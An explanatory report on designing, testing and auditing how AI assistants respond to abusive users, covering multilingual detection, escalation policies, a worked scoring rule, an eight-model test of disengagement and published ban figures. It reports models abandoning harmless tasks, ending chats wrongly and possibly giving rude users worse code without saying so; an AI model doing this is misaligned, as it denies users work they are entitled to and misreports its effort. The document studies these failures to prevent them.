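Sabadin and colleagues advise platforms to send uncertain cases in poorly served languages to people who speak them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) also concludes that subtle cases still need human oversight, even where an AI judge gives a useful first assessment. Reviewers need to know the dialect as well as the language. In the study by Dorn and colleagues, profanity typical of African American English influenced both the models and annotators from outside the community more than it influenced annotators from within it.

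A person can't review an insult in the few seconds before an assistant replies, and sending every doubtful message to a reviewer would expose a lot of private conversation. Human review therefore suits account restrictions and appeals better than objections or warnings. A company with nobody who reads Tamil shouldn't restrict accounts for abuse in Tamil.

### A lower maximum step

A company can also limit how far the product escalates where abuse detection is weak. For example, it might let the product end conversations in English, but only let it object and keep helping in Hindi written in Latin script. A false flag in Hindi would then cause the user only brief irritation, however often it happens. This is the most reliable way to avoid ending conversations wrongly, because it doesn't depend on the detector improving.

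The drawback is that someone who is severely abusive in Hindi gets a milder response than someone equally abusive in English. Users could also switch languages to avoid having a chat closed. Neither problem matters much in a private coding chat. In customer support, where an employee may take over, the company can compensate by warning the employee and letting them decide what to do.

When a conversation mixes languages, the lowest of their maximums should apply. The company can raise that maximum once native speakers have checked enough harmless conversations to show that the AI would wrongly end them about as rarely as in English. It should then recheck the other languages, because training that improves results in one language can worsen them in another. When Ng and colleagues gave the open model Gemma extra training on hate speech in several languages, its F1 score rose by nearly 12 points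 in Singlish but fell by 12 in Mandarin.

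## Writing the policy

A company has to write down every choice it makes about how its product handles abuse, including limits such as letting it close chats in English but only object in Hindi. It can write principles or rules. A principle such as "respond no more harshly than necessary, and keep helping while there is work to do" lets the model choose the step, while a rule such as "warn the user after the second slur" fixes the step in advance.

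### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide the work

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Its replacement, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), relies mostly on "good values and judgment" and explains the rules it keeps, in the hope that Claude could usually work them out for itself. Anthropic wants Claude to feel free to set boundaries openly in response to insults, malice or sustained abuse, but the document doesn't specify how many insults justify this or what Claude should write.

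Firmer limits come from narrower instructions, such as those for the tool that closes chats. Anthropic may also give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific issues where Claude lacks context, such as medical advice, and it wants Claude to prioritize these over general helpfulness. A rule on when to warn an abusive user would fit among these guidelines.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override "root" rules in a conversation. Below them are rules that only OpenAI can change, then defaults that developers can change, then defaults that users can change by asking. The lowest level is guidelines, which context can override without an explicit request. For instance, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

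The October 2026 update kept this order but moved somewhat towards judgment. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need to handle situations their instructions don't address, and it organises the Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added a default on following relevant social norms and dropped much of its detailed style guidance. But in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) still sees rules of action in OpenAI's approach where Anthropic emphasises character, and thinks the gap has, if anything, widened.

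The style guidance affects how an assistant objects. In one example from the 2025 edition, an increasingly frustrated user snaps, "I don't want to hear about both sides!" The approved reply changes approach and ignores the tone, which is the lowest step on the ladder. Elsewhere, OpenAI marked "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" as a bad way to refuse a sexual scene because it might sound judgmental. "I won't engage with insults" sounds similar, so a business that cares how its assistant sounds should supply its own sample objections.

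### What rules and judgment each do badly

Rules are more predictable than judgment. OpenAI admits that a model could in theory derive many of its defaults from higher principles, but says that doing so on the fly would make its behaviour harder to predict. Rules also make decisions easier to review, since it's much easier to check whether a user sent two slurs before the warning than whether the model was right to judge that the abuse warranted one.

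A written policy doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with other models as judges, and found "significant and consistent discrepancies". Software that counts warnings can enforce a rule more reliably than a model given the rule in writing, but it still relies on a detector to identify slurs, and the detector can be wrong.

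Known rules are also easy to game. If the third insult brings a warning, a user can stop at two, wait and start again. If the model decides case by case instead, users can try to argue it out of a decision, and a claim like "I'm testing you for my company" might persuade it. Under the 2025 Spec, models should not let a user's commands or moral appeals change how they read higher-level principles. This works well against jailbreaks but less well for abuse, because the assistant needs to listen to the novelist who truthfully says "that was my character shouting."

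Judgment is clearly better than fixed rules for unusual cases, because no list will anticipate every user with a vocal tic, every translator and every joke between a regular user and an assistant. The first edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) reserved fixed rules for high-stakes situations and said they weren't the right tool for many other conflicts. By that standard, the wording of an objection should be left to judgment, but cutting off a claimant or someone in a crisis is serious enough for a fixed rule.

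As a sensible compromise, the rule can set the harshest step allowed, and the model can choose that step or a gentler one. Users who argue with the model can then only persuade it to be more lenient, and the model can ignore a high abuse score when it recognises that the text is fiction. The drawback is that two equally abusive users may get different treatment, which seems acceptable in a private chat.

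### What a complete policy has to settle

| What to settle | A workable answer for a coding assistant |
|---|---|
| What counts | Insults, slurs, threats or degrading language that users direct at the assistant in their own voice |
| Severity levels | Mild insults and slurs, with examples that native speakers have rated in each language |
| Memory within a conversation | Software records earlier abuse and any warning |
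| Memory across conversations | None for the ladder; every new chat starts clean |
| How past abuse fades | Each civil message reduces the weight of earlier insults |
| The required warning | No chat closes unless the user has seen a warning and then repeated the conduct |
| Exceptions | A possible crisis, unfinished agent work, and speech the user can't control |
| The way back | Edit an earlier message or open a new chat, as the closing notice explains |
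| What a business may change | The wording, the thresholds and the highest step, but not the warning or the crisis exception |

A policy on abuse should use borderline examples. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle many of the new examples in the Model Spec, so they teach little about difficult cases. Such a policy can easily make the same mistake by including "you stupid machine, I hope they delete you", which everyone can classify. It should instead include "You're useless", said right after a second failed fix, and explain why this doesn't yet count as abuse.

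Software should keep the record within a conversation because the model may not see all of it. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may cut a very long conversation down to the newest and most relevant parts without the user knowing. If the warning is cut, a model working from the text alone might repeat it, or close the chat on the assumption that it had already given one. The software should also recalculate the record when a user edits an earlier message. Otherwise, if the programmer deletes "a pathetic waste of electricity", the insult will still count against the programmer in the new branch.

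OpenAI's general guidance on memory across conversations also suits insults well. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section of the October 2026 Spec, under which models shouldn't use context merely because it is available or treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. Under the same section, users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. A programmer who lost their temper on Monday and gets curt answers on Tuesday has good reason to wonder whether the remembered insults made the answers worse.

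Keeping a lasting record may also break a supplier's rules. Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to score people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without notification or consent. It exempts content moderation, so a score that is deleted when the chat ends is probably fine, but a permanent rudeness rating for each user looks a lot like what Anthropic bans. It also forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, which is another reason to score what users write rather than how angry they seem.

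The policy must also specify who may turn off each part of the ladder, and OpenAI's levels of authority are useful for this. If the whole policy were a user-level default, someone could write "never object to how I talk to you" and then be as abusive as they liked. Letting users turn off objections is harmless, because a user who has asked not to hear them is unlikely to learn from them. Control over closing a chat must belong at a higher level, to the business that runs the product. The company that supplies the model must control the required warning, at a higher level still, because otherwise a business could remove it.

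OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it expects those with overly restrictive rules to lose customers. Competition can protect a programmer, who can switch to another coding assistant, but not someone claiming a government benefit, who can't choose another government. The fixed part of the policy has to protect people in that position.

### A small scoring rule

The following rule is an invented illustration and not any company's policy. Each message gets a weight: 0 if it is neutral, 1 for a mild insult and 3 for a slur. The software then updates a running score:

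new score = 0.7 × previous score + weight of the new message

The assistant sets a boundary at 2 and warns at 4. The product ends the conversation at 6, but only if the user has already had a warning. Multiplying by 0.7 makes old abuse fade, so that two neutral messages cut the score roughly in half. Suppose a user sends two mild insults, a slur, a civil message and two more slurs:

| Message | Weight | Calculation | Score | What happens |
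|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0 + 1 | 1.00 | Nothing |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 × 1.00 + 1 | 1.70 | Nothing |
| 3 | 3 | 0.7 × 1.70 + 3 | 4.19 | Warning |
| 4 | 0 | 0.7 × 4.19 + 0 | 2.93 | Nothing |
| 5 | 3 | 0.7 × 2.93 + 3 | 5.05 | Nothing new, as the user already has a warning |
| 6 | 3 | 0.7 × 5.05 + 3 | 6.54 | The conversation ends |

Working through this rule exposes some gaps. The score is still above 2 after the fourth message, so an assistant following the rule literally would object to a civil message. The rule has to specify that only an abusive message can trigger a step.

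The user also never receives a plain objection, because the first slur raises the score past both lower thresholds at once. Skipping the objection fails the necessity test. If the warning said that another slur would close the chat, the fifth message shows that the warning was false.

Two changes fix this. The assistant may not use a step until it has used the gentler one before it, and after a warning, the chat ends at the next abusive message that leaves the score at 4 or more. In the example, the objection now comes at the third message and the warning at the fifth, and the chat still ends at the sixth. Because of how the score fades, a slur in any of the three messages after a warning will always end the chat, so the assistant can state this in the warning.

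### Should endless mild insults earn a warning?

If every message contains a mild insult, the score climbs to 1, 1.7, 2.19 and 2.53, then more and more slowly. It levels off where fading removes exactly as much as each new insult adds:

s = 0.7s + 1, so s = 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.33

The assistant therefore objects at the third insult and never warns the user, however many follow. In the coding case, it would respond to "moron", "garbage" and "a pathetic waste of electricity" with one objection, delivered with the third fix. Objecting at "garbage" and warning after "a pathetic waste of electricity" would have been harsher but also defensible.

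This is probably right for the programmer, who still has an error to fix. It is harder to defend for a user who asks for nothing and sends "idiot" two hundred times, yet the rule gives both the same score.

Slower fading wouldn't separate the two users. With 0.85 in place of 0.7 and the original thresholds, steady mild insults would bring a warning at the sixth message and end the chat at the fifteenth, whether or not there was work to do. It would be better to also count consecutive insulting messages that contain no request. For example, five in a row could bring a warning, and five more could end the chat. The other user would reach that limit in ten messages, while the programmer would never come near it.

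### How a user could exploit the rule

Under the original version, a user can alternate slurs and neutral messages forever. The score after each slur approaches 3 / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 5.88, just short of 6, so the user gets a warning but the chat never closes. The repaired version closes the chat at the third slur. If a user sends one slur in every four messages, the score never exceeds about 3.95, and neither version gives a warning.

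How much this matters depends on the other three messages. If they are real questions about the code, the user is mostly working and the rule applies as intended, but if each one just says "ok", they are padding. The policy can let a message reduce the score only if it moves the task forward, although the model again has to judge whether it does.

Users can also exploit the weights by putting ten slurs in one message, which counts as much as a single slur. They can write "m0ron", split an insult across three messages, or put it in quotation marks and attribute it to a friend. It makes more sense to allow most of these tricks, because a rule that covered each one would be longer and would catch more translators and novelists, while preventing only a few extra insults in a private chat.

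The company should publish the conduct it objects to, the consequences and some examples. A user who knows that slurs lead to a warning and then to a closed chat can behave accordingly. The company needn't publish the exact rate of fading, 0.7, which is useful mainly to someone who wants to stay just below the limit.

A more basic weakness is that the score measures severity, not certainty. Three false flags for slurs in a row end a conversation just as three correct ones do, and a novelist's angry scene could easily trigger them. The policy therefore needs a separate check for whether a flag is certain enough to act on, with a threshold that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For the same reason, the score works better as an upper limit on what the model may do than as an instruction.

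### Changing the rule for other products

The repaired rule can suit very different products with a few changes:

| | Children's tutor | Coding agent | Benefits helpline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a mild insult | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Boundary at | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Warning at | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| What reduces the score | Each civil message | Each civil message, and each half hour of work | Each civil message |
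| Highest step | A pause of a few minutes | Closing the thread at a stable point | Handling only the claim, then passing it to a person |

The tutor objects to the first insult, because children may still be forming habits. If mild insults continue steadily, it gives a warning at the seventh message and imposes a short pause at the eighth. A child may not know what a slur means, so the tutor should briefly explain it when objecting. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe principles for users aged 13 to 17, introduced in December 2025 on the view that teenagers benefit from clearer boundaries. They also encourage models to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. Calling the tutor stupid isn't such a risk, and a tutor that reports every insult to a parent will teach children to hide things from it. "I'm stupid and I wish I was dead" is different, and the tutor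 must not treat it as abuse.

A coding agent can work for an hour between two messages from the user. If only messages reduced the score, an insult from the morning could still count in full in the afternoon. Counting each half hour that passes as a neutral message lowers a score of 5.05 to 2.48 after an hour. The agent also reads a lot of text that the user didn't write, such as error logs, web pages and other people's code comments. The 2025 Spec gives tool output and quoted text no authority to instruct the model by default, and the policy can use the same distinction to exclude such text from the score.

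People who contact a benefits helpline may be frightened about money, and some will be rude. If each mild insult has a weight of 0.5, the score for a steady run of them levels off at 1.67, which is too low to trigger even an objection. Slurs still trigger one, and a third in a row triggers the highest step. At that step, the bot deals only with the claim and then hands the person over to a member of staff, much as the clinic's chatbot would with a prescription. The warning has to describe this step, because "this chat will close" could frighten someone into abandoning a claim.

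The helpline also has the least freedom to change the rest of the policy. Whatever a business instructs, Anthropic wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with so they can look for help elsewhere. Anthropic also requires businesses to tell people when an AI recommendation contributes to a decision about their access to benefits. The agency should disclose at least as much when it restricts a claimant's contact after a bot's report. It should write to the claimant to explain that an AI system judged the messages abusive, attach the messages, and name a person who can reverse the decision.

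## Testing and auditing the policy

Staff can reverse individual wrong decisions about benefits claimants, but the agency also needs to know how often its bot makes them. Models don't always follow written rules, so the agency has to test the bot before release and keep checking it afterwards.

### A test of eight models

Guey and colleagues ran the closest thing to a ready-made test. In July 2026 they sent scripted conversations to eight models through an API, a connection that lets software use a model without the company's chat app. Each conversation had five user messages. In the abusive conversations, the first message was a harmless request, and the next four moved from frustration to an insult, personal abuse and sustained abuse, all about the same task. There were eight of these scripts, two each for coding, factual questions, planning and writing. The researchers ran each script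 three times in English and three times in Chinese, which gave 48 abusive conversations per model. Another eight conversations per model expressed frustration throughout but contained no personal insults. In total, the test produced 448 conversations and 2,240 replies.

Three other models (GLM-5.2, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Kimi K2.6) judged each reply, and the majority decided. The researchers hid from these judges which model had written the reply. The table counts replies to the fifth message, out of 48 for each model:

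| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Offers further help | Does some of the task | Sets a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
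| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the differences in the first column. The researchers shuffled the model names within each set of matching conversations 100,000 times, and no shuffle produced differences as large as the real ones.

Four models never left for good, but they treated the user very differently. Claude Fable 5 offered further help every time but did some of the task in only 7 replies, while Grok 4.5 did some of it in 44 of its 48 replies. Grok 4.5 also set a boundary in 36 replies, so it did both in at least 32. GPT-5.5 did both in at least 26 replies, and Claude Fable 5 in at most 7. When the request is harmless, the proportionality test favours objecting while continuing to help, and by that standard Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did best. Across all eight models, only 142 of the 384 final replies did any of the task.

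Hard disengagement appeared in none of the replies to the first three messages, in 4 of 384 replies to the fourth and in 62 of 384 to the fifth. A test that stopped after three messages would have recorded no hard disengagement from any of the eight models. Zeng and colleagues also found that real insults tend to build up over a session, so test scripts need to run for several turns.

The frustrated conversations covered only two of the eight tasks. On those two tasks, hard disengagement occurred in 1 of 64 frustrated conversations and 11 of 96 abusive ones. One would hope for such a difference, but the insults may not have caused it, because the two kinds of script also differed in other ways.

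### Limits of the test

A real programmer may calm down if the assistant fixes the function at the second message, but the scripted user sends the next insult whatever the assistant does. The test therefore can't show whether a fix or an objection calms anyone down.

The study also tested only the models' text responses, without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer writes for a model) or a tool for closing a chat. The same model might behave quite differently in a company's app that had its own instructions and a working tool.

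The judges saw only the latest user message and the reply to it, but their labels for hard disengagement are fairly reliable. Two bilingual people labelled 872 replies, and the judges' F1 score against those labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.836 for hard disengagement but only 0.644 to 0.675 for soft withdrawal. Two other people, who labelled replies from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, also agreed with each other less about soft withdrawal (a kappa of 0.686) than about hard disengagement (0.816). It's often unclear whether a short reply is a soft withdrawal or just brief. The count of 42 soft withdrawals for Claude Fable 5 is therefore less reliable than its zero in the first column.

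Across all models, hard disengagement was about equally common in the two languages, occurring in 30 of 192 English conversations and 32 of 192 Chinese ones. But some models disengaged more often in English and others in Chinese, and such differences can cancel out in a total. A company that uses one model needs the figures for that model, which come from only 24 conversations per language.

### How many conversations are enough

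Zero out of 48 doesn't mean never. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a margin of error around a proportion, has a simple upper limit when the event never occurred. With n conversations and 95% confidence, it is:

1.96² / (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 / (48 + 3.84) ≈ 7.4%

A model that permanently ends one conversation in 14 could still end none in a test of 48, as Grok did. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula treats the 48 conversations as independent, and three runs of the same script in the same language are likely to go much the same way. If each set of three counts as one, n is 16 and the upper limit on the rate rises to 19%. When the reporter from The Decoder tried once to make Claude end a conversation and failed, n was 1 and the limit was 79%.

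Gemini left in 24 of 48 cases, which is compatible with a true rate between 36% and 64%. GPT-5.6 Sol left in 15, which is compatible with a true rate between 20% and 45%. These intervals overlap, so it isn't certain that Gemini leaves more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but both clearly leave more often than GPT-5.5.

Wrongful endings call for a much lower limit than 7%. Suppose a company wants to show that its product closes fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no wrongful ending in n conversations would be 0.999ⁿ. The company needs enough conversations to make such luck unlikely, say at most 5%:

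0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The test requires about 3,000 harmless conversations with no wrongful endings. To allow for one wrongful ending, the company needs about 4,750 conversations, and to allow for two, about 6,300. It has to choose the number of conversations beforehand, because adding more until the result looks good gives a bad product extra chances to pass.

A product that meets the target can still fail this test. One that wrongly closes 1 conversation in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without an error. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A company that expects its product to be only slightly better than the target should plan a larger test.

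The result also applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. A test of three thousand polite coding questions doesn't show how the policy treats novelists and forum moderators. The company should test ordinary conversations and deliberately confusing ones separately, because a combined result depends mostly on how many of each the test includes.

### Matched scripts

An audit can start with scripts, which need no real users. For each task, the tester writes four versions with the same request:

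- a calm one
- a frustrated one, with swearing at the result
- an abusive one
- an innocent one that contains hostile words, such as a scene with a bully.

The assistant makes a mistake if it warns the user or closes the chat in any version except the abusive one. The abusive version tests whether the assistant objects before warning the user, and warns the user before closing the chat.

Testers can also run the code from the calm and abusive versions, which requires no judge and can reveal a difference in quality that reading the replies won't. If the corrected function works in 90% of calm conversations and 70% of abusive ones, the assistant is giving rude users worse code without telling them.

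The test scripts should run in the finished product, with its detector and the tool that closes chats. They should also include a branch in which the user apologises after the warning, and the chat must then stay open. In other branches, the user explains that the shouting came from a character, edits the insult out of an earlier message, or mentions self-harm. If the policy uses a running score, some scripts should end with a score just below each threshold and others just above it.

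Some of these checks don't need statistics. If software enforces the rule that no chat closes without a warning, a single failure means the software has a bug. Decisions made by the model or the detector need large samples because they can be right 999 times and wrong the next.

### Paired languages

Native speakers should write each version afresh in their own language, aiming for equal severity. The company should then report each language separately.

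Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each of ten languages takes 3,000 harmless conversations per language, or 30,000 in all. Running ten tests also makes it more likely that some language passes by luck. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 everywhere, each language would have a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be 40%. With about 5,300 conversations per language, that 40% falls to 5%. Scripts can run without people, so most of the effort goes into writing enough different ones.

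A small company could do this for its two or three main languages and keep the product from closing chats in the rest.

### Replay after each model update

Companies change models often, and a new model can behave differently from the old one, as the figures for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show. A developer who switched between these two without replaying the scripts would discover the difference through users' experiences.

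A model can change without its name changing. Guey and colleagues recorded the identifier returned with each reply. It included a date for five of the eight models, but was only a name for Qwen3 Max, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It therefore makes sense to replay a small set of scripts every week or so, as well as after every known change to the model, its instructions, the detector or the closing tool.

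A small replay can detect only large changes. If an update doubled the rate of wrongly ended conversations from 1 to 2 in 1,000, the tester would need about 23,500 harmless conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Running the same fixed scripts before and after an update prevents changes in the users from affecting the comparison. Comparing live figures seems easier, but a rise in closed chats after a launch might come from many new users trying to provoke the model. In the data from Zeng and colleagues, hostility seemed to depend mostly on who was using a model.

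### Review of real endings

After release, the most efficient check is to read a random sample of the chats that the product closed. Suppose it closes 2,000 of 10 million chats in a month. Reviewers read 200 of the closed chats and judge that 20 were closed wrongly, which is 10%, with a margin from about 7% to 15%. This means the product wrongly closed around 200 chats that month, and almost certainly between 130 and 300. That is about one in 50,000 of all chats, and scripted tests would need an enormous number of runs to confirm a rate that low.

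Two people who know the language should read each chat separately and answer the same questions:

- Was this abuse, directed at the assistant in the user's own voice?
- Had the user seen a clear warning?
- Would an objection or a pause have been enough?
- What work did the user lose?

If the model recorded a reason for closing the chat, the reviewers should see it only after they have answered, since a confident explanation could sway them.

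Reviewers should also read some chats in which the AI warned the user but did not end the conversation. A translator who gets an absurd warning may leave, and reviewers who read only the chats the AI ended would miss that mistake. To find missed abuse, reviewers need a separate sample of unflagged conversations.

A large provider can easily draw random samples of conversations. Anthropic sampled 4,459,238 at random for a study of how people use Claude for support and companionship.

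Monthly sampling is too slow to catch a sudden fault. OpenAI reported that it had wrongly suspended some accounts in one incident. *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), from the outage tracker Pulsetic, dates the incident to 5 June 2026 and puts its length at just under three hours. Nothing suggests that abuse was involved, but a broken abuse detector could lock people out in the same way. An alarm triggered by a jump in the hourly number of endings would catch such a fault long before a reviewer did. OpenAI also had to repair subscriptions and credits, so restoring access may not fix everything.

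### Appeals

After Claude closes a chat, the user can easily carry on elsewhere, so a single closure probably needs no formal appeal. The feedback Anthropic invites on closed chats is still worth reading, because it comes from the people most likely to have spotted a mistake.

Users whose accounts are restricted need a proper way to appeal. Anthropic lets banned users export their data and appeal through a form, which they must log in with the banned account to reach. OpenAI takes appeals by email and reverses the penalty if the appeal succeeds. But it says only that it "may" notify users with details and reasons, and users who don't know the reason for a penalty can hardly argue against it.

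The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of accuracy. A low share could mean that the original decisions were good, or that both the decisions and the appeal reviews were careless. To tell these apart, the company can give a sample of rejected appeals to a new reviewer who doesn't know the earlier result. It should also turn every successful appeal into a test script, with personal details removed, and test the next model on it before release.

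### What to log

None of this works unless the company can reconstruct what happened. For the programmer with the broken function, the log entry for the warning could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Insult aimed at the assistant, message 6 |
| Step | Warning, with a corrected function |
| Earlier steps | Objection at message 5; no earlier warning |
| Policy version | In effect from 12 November 2026 |
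| Model and detector | The exact version of each |
| Language | English |

It is easy to forget to record the policy version with each penalty. The rules in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) took effect about five weeks after the announcement. A reviewer who examines a late-October penalty in December has to apply the old text, but could easily apply the new one if the record has no version number.

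### The privacy cost

Such a log records people at their worst, often late at night and angry about something else. An employer or the other side in a divorce might want to see it. Governments already ask AI companies for users' data. OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of users' accounts in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 62 cases. In the first half of 2026 it received 146, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. As far as anyone knows, these requests weren't about insults, but an authority can demand a record only if the company has kept one.

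A company can reduce the risk by storing less. The entry above records only the kind of abuse and the message number, without any words from the conversation. It doesn't need a name either, because a policy that starts every chat with a clean record doesn't use a user's history. The company can count objections in a daily total instead of logging each one. Restricting an account does require knowing whose it is, which is another reason to keep restrictions rare.

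Nobody can review an appeal without the text of the chat. In an older policy update, Anthropic set its default retention period at 30 days. If a company deleted chats on that schedule, the evidence would be gone when a user appealed after six weeks. The company could keep the text of a disputed chat until the time for appeal runs out and then delete it. If the closed chat stays in the user's history, the reviewer can instead ask the user for permission to open it, and then the company needs no second copy.

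Outside researchers can check some things without reading transcripts. Anthropic has let partners at Stanford and Oxford study groups of similar conversations, after redacting or removing a few of the groups (those withheld from Stanford contained about 4% of the conversations). A similar arrangement could reveal that many of the chats the AI ended involve fiction, though it couldn't settle whether ending a particular chat was fair. The company would still decide what the researchers see.

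### What companies publish

Anthropic regularly publishes how many accounts it bans. The newest row below comes from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which the company updated in July, and the others from Anthropic's January edition of the same page and from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025):

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
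|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. The figures aren't broken down by reason, so they don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes or became more willing to admit them. The shares of bans overturned on appeal are also approximate, since some appeals concern bans from an earlier period.

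The figures also don't show how many bans were wrong. Appeals overturned 42,000, which is a rough minimum. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the rest were wrongly banned as often as those who appealed, the total would be 1.2 million. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal and many of the accounts may have been automated.

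These figures are nearly useless for auditing responses to abuse of the assistant. They all predate the rule against cruelty to models, and Anthropic's main response under that rule is to end the conversation, which doesn't count as a ban.

OpenAI's headline figures cover government requests and child safety. Its data on bans and complaints appear in its filings under the EU's Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company files warnings under "Suspension", so readers can't tell how many users were only warned and how many lost access. Anthropic files similar data, but only for the parts of Claude.ai that the Act covers. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) notes that the official templates are "not always suitable" for such a service.

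Social media companies face more outside checking. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. That is about three times Anthropic's latest share, but most of those decisions probably concerned single posts rather than whole accounts, so the comparison is weak evidence of who is more accurate. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the EU's out-of-court dispute bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube but no AI assistant, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The gap in oversight may narrow a little, since Search Engine Journal reports that the Commission has put ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act's stricter rules for very large search engines. Those rules include a yearly independent audit, though auditors of a search engine may never examine how it responds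 to abusive users.

No company appears to publish how often its assistant ends conversations, let alone how often it does so wrongly. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, found no such figure for Claude. Anthropic has said only that the "vast majority" of users will never experience this, which would be true even if Claude had ended conversations with one user in twenty. The nearest substitute is Ensign and colleagues' very broad estimate of how often models would leave real conversations for any reason.

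A company could fill this gap by publishing four numbers for each language: how many conversations took place, how many the product closed, how many of those closures followed a warning, and what share of a reviewed sample of closures was wrong. It could do this without revealing anything users wrote.
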